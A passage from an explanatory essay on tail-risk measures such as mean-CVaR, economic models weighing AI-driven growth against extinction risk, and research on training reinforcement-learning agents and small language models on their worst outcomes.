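Only CVaR satisfies one more axiom, which Han and colleagues call *lower semicontinuity* and others call *prudence*. In terms of outcomes, it requires that when a series of approximations gets closer and closer to the true position, their scores do not settle above the true score.

A gamble that pays n with probability 1/n, and nothing otherwise, becomes less likely to pay as n grows. In the limit, it pays nothing.

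| Chance | Gain | Mean | CVaR | Score at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score stays at 0.5 however unlikely the gain becomes, then drops to 0 in the limit. In general it stays at 1 − λ, so only λ = 1 satisfies the axiom. If the gain were n² instead of n, the score would grow without limit as the chance of any gain approached 0. Han and colleagues use a series like the one in the table to prove that CVaR is the only score that satisfies lower semicontinuity together with the other axioms.

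Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) reach the same choice by a different argument in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. They imagine a regulator who assigns two losses to two institutions by tossing a coin. The toss adds risk, because either institution might get the worse loss. Their new axiom requires that a side payment between the institutions, agreed in advance, can cancel the added risk. Together with aversion to risk, monotonicity, proportional scaling and a convention about sure losses, this axiom leaves exactly the weighted averages of the mean and CVaR. Adding prudence then removes the mean, and in both papers it is the only axiom that does so.

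The coin-toss axiom also excludes an average of two CVaRs at different tail levels, unless one of them is the mean. It therefore excludes the kind of combination Mansini and colleagues used for extreme events.

The vanishing gain points to a weakness in any rule that counts the upside without limit. The path with five outcomes scores −9.7 at λ = 0.5. Suppose an enthusiast persuades the forecasters to move a one-in-a-million chance from the transformative benefits to an outcome worth 20 million. The mean rises from 13.6 to about 33.6 and the score rises to +0.3, so the path now beats the world as it is because of a possibility that no evidence could confirm or rule out.

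Lower semicontinuity does not prevent the opposite trick. A 1/n chance of losing n has a CVaR of −20 for every n of 20 or more, and the axiom allows this because it only rules out scores that are too favorable. Under a pure tail rule, someone can therefore block a project by describing a harm that is remote but terrible enough. The mean-CVaR score is open to both tricks, but more so to this one. At λ = 0.5, a 1/n chance of losing n subtracts 10.5 points for these values of n, while a 1/n chance of gaining n adds 0.5.

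### Do the axioms bind a choice about AI?

These axioms come from research on how much capital a bank or insurer should hold. They fit AI most naturally where AI itself takes financial risks. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar set and defines a risk measure as a rule that assigns a capital requirement to an uncertain loss. Deciding whether to build advanced AI is a different kind of problem, so each axiom needs its own justification there.

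Monotonicity needs the least justification. If one path turns out at least as well as another in every circumstance, it is hard to see why anyone should rank it lower. This is enough to reject mean minus variance and penalties above 1, both for AI and for banks.

Translation invariance has a clear meaning in banking, where adding a dollar of cash reduces the required capital by a dollar. No reserve could make up for human extinction, so here translation invariance means only that adding the same improvement to every outcome shouldn't change which path is best. That seems reasonable for small improvements, but people who already had long lives and plenty of everything might be less willing to gamble for more. Proportional scaling is also doubtful, because it produces the all-or-nothing answers described earlier.

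Concentration aversion has a better justification, which Han and colleagues base on dangerous kinds of dependence between risks. They count a kind of dependence as dangerous if adding more and more such risks to a pool never averages the danger away, and they prove that this requires neighboring risks in the pool to share a tail event. The concern applies to AI because many copies of one model could fail in the same circumstances. But as the two deployments showed, the axiom also rules out any distinction between catastrophes inside the tail, which is a serious drawback if one of them is extinction.

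Lower semicontinuity matters most here because it is the axiom that removes the mean. It is meant to stop a bank from holding less capital because its model includes a tiny chance of a huge profit that doesn't exist. *On Prudence of Risk Measures* (Gao, Leung and Xanthos, 2026) gives a similar reason for wanting a measure to be prudent. The figures from a series of approximations then give an upper bound on the true risk, which is useful to a regulator.

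But a capital requirement only sets how large a cushion a bank needs. Han and colleagues treat choosing a portfolio as a separate problem, for which they require only monotonicity and concentration aversion. Both are compatible with using the mean. Choosing among AI paths is much closer to choosing a portfolio than to setting a capital requirement, because the benefits are a large part of the reason to choose any path. The axioms therefore don't require judging AI by its tail alone.

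Someone who keeps the mean can still guard against gains of vanishing probability by putting a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. A result by Gao and colleagues implies that the mean then meets the requirement it otherwise breaks. Once the gain reaches the ceiling, its counted value stays fixed while its probability keeps shrinking, so its contribution to the mean approaches zero. A one-in-a-million chance can add at most 0.001 to the mean under a ceiling of 1,000, but a ceiling of 20 million would let the enthusiast's trick work exactly as before.

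## How much depends on how the benefits are valued?

In one economic model, the best choice can be to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a 4% chance, depending on how much people are assumed to gain from becoming very rich. Growth and annual risk are the same in both cases. A tail weight counts against whatever advantage AI has left, so a weight that makes rejecting AI the best choice in one model may hardly affect the choice in another.

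### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long humanity should run an AI that speeds up growth but might end the world. The working paper became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest model, running the AI for T years raises consumption per person at rate g, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the annual risk. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume at the new level forever. The aim is to choose T to maximize

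expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀e^(gT)

Here c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is utility, which measures how good life is at consumption c. Extinction has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a share g. That is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The extra year also adds a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which rearranges to

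v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out.

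How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, so ln c has to rise by 4 for v to reach 10, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is only 57% higher.

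| Curvature γ | Best running time | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the best running time is zero in all three rows. With log utility, this means that raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows δ well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

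People with different incomes would also disagree. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. Even at a 2% annual risk, that person would do best to run the AI for a little over five years, with a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would never start it.

### The ceiling on consumption

At γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. In the two-outcome model, the benefit B is therefore at most one-sixth of the loss L, so even immediate, infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

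Jones also built a fuller model, in which the economy grows at 2% a year without AI and adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. At γ = 2, an AI that produced infinite consumption would justify a risk of up to 7.1%. This is half of one in seven, because at the model's discount rate, ordinary growth would deliver half of the possible gain anyway. With log utility, which has no upper limit, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer γ above 1.

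Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that explains and extends the model, relays an objection to this ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited wealth can probably live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. If AI keeps inventing such things, the ceiling may rise.

Other evidence supports a flatter curve. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, infers γ from studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income. In the model, a 1% rise in consumption raises that value by γ + 1/v percent. Estimates of this percentage from the studies range from 0.5 to 1, and 1/v is about 0.17, so γ is roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

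The best choice varies greatly across that range. At γ = 0.5, utility is 4 + 2√c, and v falls from 6 toward 2 as people get richer, so it never reaches 10. The best choice is then to run the AI forever, even though extinction becomes almost certain. But the studies compare people at incomes that exist now, so they can't measure the value of a 55-fold increase, and the answer for AI depends on that value.

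The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer lives, because a longer life multiplies utility, whereas each increase in consumption adds less utility than the last. Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Curvature γ | Acceptable risk, faster growth only | Acceptable risk, with longer lives |
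| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the 29% comes from longer lives. Halving the death rate cuts the model's effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. When γ = 2 and consumption is infinite, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, so that fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. Jones checks this with a simpler world in which the same number of people are born each year. There, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50% with no discounting. This result depends on counting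 future people's extra years as fully as anyone else's.

### Adding a tail weight to the growth model

Unlike the calculations above, the ones below give the tail extra weight. They apply the mean-CVaR score to utility in the simplest model, with a tail level of 5%, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. They are illustrations, not results from the cited papers.

Extinction is worth zero, so while its probability p is below 5%, the score is

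score = (1 − kp) × u(c), with k = 1 + 19λ

Once p reaches 5%, which takes 5.1 years, extinction fills the whole tail and CVaR is zero. From then on,

score = (1 − λ) × (1 − p) × u(c)

Never starting the AI scores 6 for any λ. The best running times are:

| Tail weight λ | Log utility | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 years (33% risk) | 4.5 years (4.4% risk) |
| 0.01 | 40 years | 2.9 years (2.9%) |
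| 0.02 | 40 years | 1.6 years (1.6%) |
| 0.03 | 40 years | 0.5 years (0.5%) |
| 0.04 | 40 years | 0 |
| 0.10 | 40 years | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 2, the best running time falls smoothly as λ rises and reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.035. The chance of extinction stays below 5% throughout, so each extra month still affects the tail. Starting is worthwhile only if 6k < 10, which means k must be below about 1.67, and k passes that value at λ ≈ 0.035.

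With log utility, the tail weight λ does not affect the choice until it reaches a threshold, where the choice changes completely. The tail is saturated after 5.1 years, so λ reduces the score of every longer run by the same proportion, and the 40-year run remains the best of them. Its expected utility is 6.70, so its score is 6.70 × (1 − λ), which drops below 6 when λ is about 0.105.

Just below that weight, the ranking of the options is very odd. At λ = 0.10, running the AI for 40 years scores 6.03, never starting scores 6, and stopping after five years scores only about 5.6. Someone who followed the score would choose the 40-year run, with its 33% chance of extinction, but would rather never start than stop after five years, which carries a 5% chance.

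The smooth decline at γ = 2 also depends on the tail level. If the tail is the worst 1%, a 4.4% risk fills it, so the best running time stays at 4.5 years until λ reaches about 0.014, then drops straight to zero.

### Growth without AI, and pauses

The simplest model assumes the economy grows only while the AI is running, which favors running it. Houlden lets the economy grow at 2% a year once the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the AI is no longer worth running. The change is smaller when AI brings 30% growth, since 2% a year adds little for people who are already that rich.

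Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause always makes a longer run worthwhile afterward, but it delays the benefits. It raises welfare only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, and in the cases where it lowers that value, the loss is around 0.4%.

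If each year of pausing cuts the risk by about 10%, a five-year pause would bring it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind the original post's table of best pauses had found local optima instead of global ones, and that corrected code shows pausing is best in some additional cases. The post still contains the old table.

With log utility and a tail weight between 0.035 and 0.105, the score first falls as the running time increases and then rises to a higher peak at 40 years. This peak is easy to miss, because a search that started at zero and looked only at nearby values would stay at zero.

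### Years of life instead of consumption

Bostrom compared about 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to about 1,400 with it, and found that launching raises life expectancy if the risk of immediate death is below 97%. Adding a tail weight changes this surprisingly little. If the 40 years are certain, death at launch counts as zero, and the risk x is above 5%, launching scores higher when

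(1 − λ) × (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

At λ = 0.5, the acceptable risk is 94%. It is still 71% at λ = 0.9 and 43% at λ = 0.95, but drops to 4.9% at λ = 1, where only the tail counts.

The next table compares this case with three others. Two come from the model with a single immediate risk, at γ = 2. The third is Bostrom's less hopeful case, in which AI raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60.

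| | Faster growth | Faster growth and longer lives | 40 to 1,400 years | 40 to 60 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of success ÷ value without AI | 1.05 | 1.41 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Acceptable risk at λ = 0 | 4.9% | 29% | 97% | 33% |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.7% | 21% | 97% | 26% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 94% | 3.2% |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 71% | 1.8% |
| λ = 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

The other rows follow from the first. When extinction is worth zero and makes up the whole tail, the score is (1 − λ) times the mean, so AI beats the baseline only if its mean is more than 1/(1 − λ) times the baseline's. With log utility, the best available mean is 6.70, which is 12% above the baseline of 6, so AI scores worse for any λ above 0.105. At the same 33% risk, Bostrom's average person can expect 938 years, compared with a baseline of 40, so AI scores worse only if λ is above about 0.96.

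A tail weight of 0.5 doesn't represent a fixed degree of caution about AI, since it rules out any risk above 0.5% in one column and allows a 94% risk in another. The assumption that success is worth 35 times as much as going without matters more than the choice between money and years of life. The last column also measures years, but its results are much closer to those in the second.

Treating the 40 years as certain also has a large effect. Bostrom's models use a constant death rate, under which the shortest 5% of remaining lifespans without AI average only about one year. If the baseline's score includes that tail, the acceptable risk at λ = 0.9 rises from 71% to about 96%. This is the unsafe-baseline problem discussed earlier, applied to individuals.

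### Why some published limits are so low

Growiec and Prettner find that a much smaller risk is acceptable. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over economic decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%, but humanity may die out immediately. In their preferred case, with a utility curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth with AI, a planner who maximizes welfare would accept AI only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion support 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

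They also find that if extinction were certain to happen eventually, the planner would accept AI in the preferred case only if humanity had at least 196 years first, compared with 42 years under log utility. If the danger kept growing with consumption and had no upper limit, the planner would never accept AI in the preferred case.

When both models use a curvature of 2, Jones's allows a risk of 4.9% and theirs allows about 0.001%, several thousand times less. Most of that gap comes from the starting value each model gives a year of life.

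Jones adjusts the utility curve each time so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at one unit of consumption, which they interpret as the minimum needed to survive. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. This figure is presumably in dollars, since 47,000 times subsistence would be strangely high. With a strongly curved utility function, someone that far above the minimum has almost no more utility to gain but could lose all they have.

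The table shows the limits this implies, and what they would be if a year of life were worth six years of consumption and everything else stayed the same.

| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published limit on risk | Limit if a year is worth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The last column is recalculated using formulas that also reproduce the published limits. Nobody behaves as though a year of life were worth 430 years of income, let alone 47,000, so a limit of 0.28% looks much too strict to reflect ordinary preferences. The paper's broader point still holds, because even limits of 8% and 16% are below many of the AI risk estimates it includes.

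### Spending on safety

The planner can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI as given and asks what share of GDP should go to making it safer. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

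In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today are counted, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

The parameters are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Lashkari points out that the United States spends around 1% of GDP on climate change, where the dangers are better understood, and questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development.

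A tail weight increases this spending. Because the risk is below 5%, the score multiplies it by k, as if the risk were k times as large. At λ = 0.053, k is 2 and the best share is 23.2% of GDP, the same as Jones's figure for a 2% risk. Solving the model again gives about 27% at λ = 0.1 and 40% at λ = 0.5.

The effect reverses when the risk is high. If the risk started at 20% and spending could at most halve it, the tail would consist entirely of extinction at any level of spending. Each percentage point of risk removed would then have a weight of only 1 − λ, so putting more weight on the tail would mean spending less on safety.

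### Counting caution twice

The utility curve already includes an aversion to risk. Moving from log utility to γ = 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%, even without a tail weight. Someone who chooses γ = 2 because gambling with humanity seems reckless, and then adds a tail weight of λ = 0.04 for the same reason, counts the same worry twice. In this model, adding that tail weight is enough to rule out AI.

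An example from Bostrom shows how easily this happens. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, even with a bonus year for winning. One explanation is that later years of life are worth less than earlier ones, which Bostrom models with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Another is that people give extra weight to the worst outcome. With 40 years left and every year counting equally, any λ above about 0.012 makes them refuse.

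The refusal can't fully support both explanations at once. In the comparison of 40 and 1,400 years, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. A tail weight of 0.60 with no curvature does the same. Applying both lowers it to 82%, although the person's attitude to risk hasn't changed.

The value of a year of life can add a third source of caution. Economists infer it largely from what people give up to avoid small risks of death. If people treat those risks as larger than they are, the figure of 6 is already inflated. Suppose λ is 0.05, so k is 1.95. At γ = 2, running the AI even briefly is a mistake, because 1.95 × 6 is 11.7, which is more than 10. But if the figure of 6 came from people who already multiply the risk of death by 1.95, the underlying value is about 3.1. Multiplying that by 1.95 gives 6 again, which is below 10, so the AI is worth starting. Lashkari also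 raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probability of catastrophe. Adding that to the other three would count the same fear a fourth time.

A tail weight λ on top of a curved utility function can still be legitimate if it represents something the curve leaves out. The curve describes how much one person gains from more consumption, so it doesn't capture the difference between losing everyone at once and the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones notes that this difference could justify stricter limits, and adding λ for that reason isn't double counting. Growiec and Prettner also point out that a single parameter in these models sets both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, although there is no obvious reason for the two to match.

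Making utility linear in consumption and leaving all the caution to λ would avoid the overlap, but it would fail because the benefits of 10% growth would then outweigh a 1% annual risk without limit. The tail weight would only multiply that growing total by 1 − λ, so for any λ below 1, the best choice would be to run the AI forever.

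## What happens when AI systems are trained on the tail alone?

AI systems that learn only from their worst results can end up achieving nothing, even when there is a safe way to reach the goal. This has happened to simple agents in mazes and games. Language models have done better so far, and training on their worst outputs has mostly raised their average scores too. The earlier calculations assumed that the options and their odds were known. A system in training has to discover its options by trial and error, so ignoring good results can also keep it from finding the best one.

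### Training on the worst episodes

In reinforcement learning, a system called an *agent* learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the total reward from an episode is its *return*. Ordinary training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. A common method, policy gradient, makes actions more likely if they came before high returns and less likely if they came before low ones.

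In CVaR policy gradient, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm ranks them by return and updates on only the worst α share. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, that is 20 episodes. Each one's weight is its return minus the cutoff, which is the highest return among the 20. If the cutoff is −32, an episode that returned −90 has a weight of −58, so the update makes its actions less likely. An episode that returned exactly −32 has a weight of zero, as do the 380 episodes outside the worst 20, however high their returns.

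An agent trained only on its worst outcomes learns what to avoid but never learns directly from what worked. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points, less than the loss from the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean. But the guard sometimes takes far more than 32 points, so the long route has the better CVaR at the 5% level.

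The researchers trained one agent on the mean, one on the worst 5% of episodes, and one with their own remedy, CeSoR. The last column of the table shows mean-CVaR scores calculated from their results.

| Agent | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | Score at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the mean | 4 | −63 | −29.5 |
| Trained on the worst 5% | −32 | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 | −2.5 |

The agent trained on the mean took the short route. The agent trained on the worst 5% avoided the guard but never reached the goal, so it lost the full 32 points for its steps. Its CVaR is still better than the other agent's, so a pure tail rule would rank it higher. The mean-CVaR score ranks it higher only if λ is above about 0.54.

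This agent did find the long route, reaching the goal that way in about 10% of episodes early in training and by the short route in about 70%. As it learned to avoid the guard, the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50%. But no long-route episode was ever among the worst 5%, so none was used in an update. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches contained only episodes in which the agent neither met the guard nor reached the goal, all with a return of −32.

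### Why the agent stays stuck

When all the worst returns are identical, each one equals the cutoff and has a weight of zero. The algorithm has already discarded the better episodes, so it has nothing left to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call such a run of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution a *tail barrier*. In the maze, it covered up to 90% of episodes. It resembles saturation, in which the worst outcome fills the whole tail.

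A lucky batch could in principle free the agent. If the flat part covers a share β of the distribution, where β is larger than α, the chance of escaping at any point in n updates with N episodes each is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

Suppose a quarter of the distribution is flat. A batch of 400 episodes would then contain about 100 flat ones, but the agent escapes only if it contains fewer than 20. With β at 0.25 and α at 0.05, the exponent is −32, and the chance of escape over a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because N is in the exponent.

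The theorem depends on many episodes having exactly the same return, which is common when rewards come in whole points. If the returns of the bad episodes differed slightly, the agent could learn to prefer the less bad ones, though it would still learn nothing from the successes.

Greenberg and colleagues also tried an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of adjusting the policy directly. When they trained it on the worst 5%, its mean and CVaR were both −32 as well.

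### Starting from the mean

CeSoR starts training with α at 100%, so that every episode counts, and lowers it steadily to 5% over the first 80% of training. This lets the agent learn from its successes before training narrows to the tail.

In the maze, this schedule wasn't enough. The agent learned the short route while the average still mattered most, and by the time α was low, it had stopped trying the long route. Starting with an agent already trained on the mean led to the same result.

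CeSoR therefore also makes dangerous conditions more common during training. It raised the chance of meeting the guard and the size of the payment, which gave the agent a reason to prefer the long route even while α was high. This change didn't work alone either, because the agent still didn't learn from its successes. Together, the two changes produced an agent that gave up 2 points of mean to gain 56 points of CVaR. This agent has a higher mean-CVaR score than the one trained on the mean for any λ above about 0.03.

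A low return can come from bad conditions or bad actions, and CVaR policy gradient doesn't distinguish the two. CeSoR's combination works because it selects for bad conditions and still learns from the actions that succeed in them.

The researchers also ran a simulated driving task in which the agent follows an erratic car, with α set to 1%. Standard tail training did worse than training on the mean, even when judged by CVaR. CeSoR cut the tail cost by 28% compared with these methods.

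In another task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surge. The agent from standard tail training kept eight servers running all the time. The mean-trained agent usually ran four, and CeSoR usually ran five and added more during a surge. CeSoR's tail cost was 44% lower than the mean-trained agent's, and its average cost was only 7% higher. Compared with standard tail training, CeSoR's tail cost was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower. These figures imply that standard tail training cut the tail cost by about a third relative to training on the mean but raised the average cost by about 60%.

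### Keeping the good episodes

CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which isn't always possible. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this control. The method keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 10, for example, returns of −20, 10 and 500 count as −20, 10 and 10. The agent can still learn from successful episodes, but it gets no extra credit for returns above the cap.

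Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap equals the α quantile of the best tail policy's returns, any policy that maximizes the average capped return also maximizes CVaR. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula helps explain why. For a fixed threshold t, reducing the average shortfall below t is the same as raising the average of outcomes capped at t.

The right quantile is usually unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the agent's recent returns. It also sets a minimum for the cap, often slightly above what the agent would get by doing nothing. Without this minimum, the cap could sink to the level of the flat tail, and the agent would get stuck again.

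Mead and colleagues tested this in a version of the maze where the step penalty no longer stops at 32, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses about 160 points. They ran each method six times:

| Method | Long route | Short route | Never reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO, a stronger version | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

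Caution can't explain the failures in the last column, because never reaching the goal in this maze has a much worse mean and CVaR than taking the short route.

However, the quantile from the proof was not the best minimum for the cap in training. When the researchers used it, the maze agents tended to settle on the short route. A much lower minimum worked better, probably because it left the agents more room to explore.

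A betting game shows the same excessive caution. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning, and the tail level is 20%. Standard tail training taught the agent to bet almost nothing, which gave a CVaR close to zero. Betting an eighth of its tokens each time would give an average gain of about 8.7 tokens and a CVaR of about +1.2, so betting nothing is too cautious even when judged by CVaR alone. Return capping achieved a better CVaR than either form of tail training.

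*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Its method combines the standard CVaR update with a second update for those quantiles. Both updates optimize CVaR, so the objective doesn't change, but the second can learn from every episode, one step at a time.

Luo and Delage compared the methods on a maze, a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum, with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In the maze α was 10%, so standard CVaR policy gradient had only two episodes to learn from per update, and it failed. Return capping learned to reach the goal but didn't always take the safe route, although they gave it the correct quantile. The new method took the safe route consistently and also had the best CVaR on the lunar lander. They have not proved that the quantile updates lead to the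 best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

These methods help the agent search, but none makes the mean a lasting part of the objective, so the final target is still CVaR alone.

### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people would prefer. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to concentrate on the worst outputs. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both very small by current standards. The models had to finish movie reviews in a positive tone, or finish Wikipedia comments and web text without being toxic. Existing classifiers scored the results.

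Chaudhary and colleagues guarded against blindness to success by starting with models already fine-tuned on good examples, training on full batches for the first 30 rounds, and only then gradually dropping the better outputs. By the end, they were training on the worst 40% of outputs for movie reviews and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments.

GPT-2's average score on the most negative movie-review prompts was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with risk-averse training. The next table gives results from two single runs, including the average over all prompts. Each cell shows ordinary RLHF first and risk-averse training second.

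| Model and task | Average reward | Reward on the worst prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, movie reviews | 1.01 → 1.24 | −1.51 → −1.11 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| GPT-2, web text | 4.29 → 4.58 | 2.44 → 2.83 | 147.3 → 155.2 |

Both the average and the tail improved. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 4–5% in these runs and 7% for GPT-2 on movie reviews. The variety of the wording barely changed.

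The average probably rose because improving the tail in these tasks does little to worsen other results. The tail consists mostly of hostile prompts, where the models have the most room to improve, and a model can learn to write better endings for hostile reviews without writing worse ones for friendly reviews. The tasks have no equivalent of the maze's short route, which is usually better but occasionally disastrous.

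In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose tail level users can change without retraining. For comparison, they also used the earlier method to train separate models at fixed tail levels. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2, and included a task that scores how harmful the model's responses are. The table compares models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better in every row.

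| Task | Worst 20%, trained at 10% | Worst 20%, trained at 90% | Worst 80%, trained at 10% | Worst 80%, trained at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

The average over the worst 80% roughly approximates the mean. Only the reviews show a trade-off. There, concentrating training on the tail raised the average over the worst 20% by 0.37 and lowered the average over the worst 80% by 0.10. The standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25, so the loss could be due to chance. On the two safety tasks, training on the worst 10% did better on both measures.

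The adjustable model had about 1% more parameters than a fixed one. On reviews, it scored 0.67 for the worst 20% and 0.90 for the worst 80% when set to each of those levels. It roughly matched the best fixed models at both levels, but someone still has to choose the setting.

These results provide little evidence about whether the models became less helpful. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can reduce helpfulness or diversity, but in their main experiments they scored only sentiment, toxicity and harm. A model that refused every request might do well on the harm task. Chaudhary and colleagues did measure diversity, but their models only had to complete text, not answer questions.

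### Failed searches and the price of caution

Training on the tail alone can lower an agent's average performance, either because the agent fails to find the policy with the best tail or because that policy has a lower average. Better training methods can fix a failed search, but if the policy itself has a lower average, reducing that loss requires a different objective.

Most of the loss in the Guarded Maze came from a failed search for a policy. The agent trained on the worst 5% had a mean 36 points below that of the agent trained on the mean. CeSoR gave up only 2 points and had a much better tail, so the other 34 points of loss did not make the agent safer.

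In the lunar lander experiment of Mead and colleagues, landing on the right earns a bonus that averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 100. If nothing else varied, the bonus would have a CVaR of about −70 at the experiment's 20% level. An agent trained perfectly on CVaR alone would therefore land on the left and give up 70 points on average. Under a mean-CVaR objective at the same tail level, landing on the right would score higher for any λ below about 0.5.

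In Luo and Delage's version, the bonus for landing on the right averages zero, so avoiding the right doesn't lower the average return. A high average return in this version shows that the search succeeded, but it doesn't show that tail objectives generally sacrifice little average return.

### From training to a single decision

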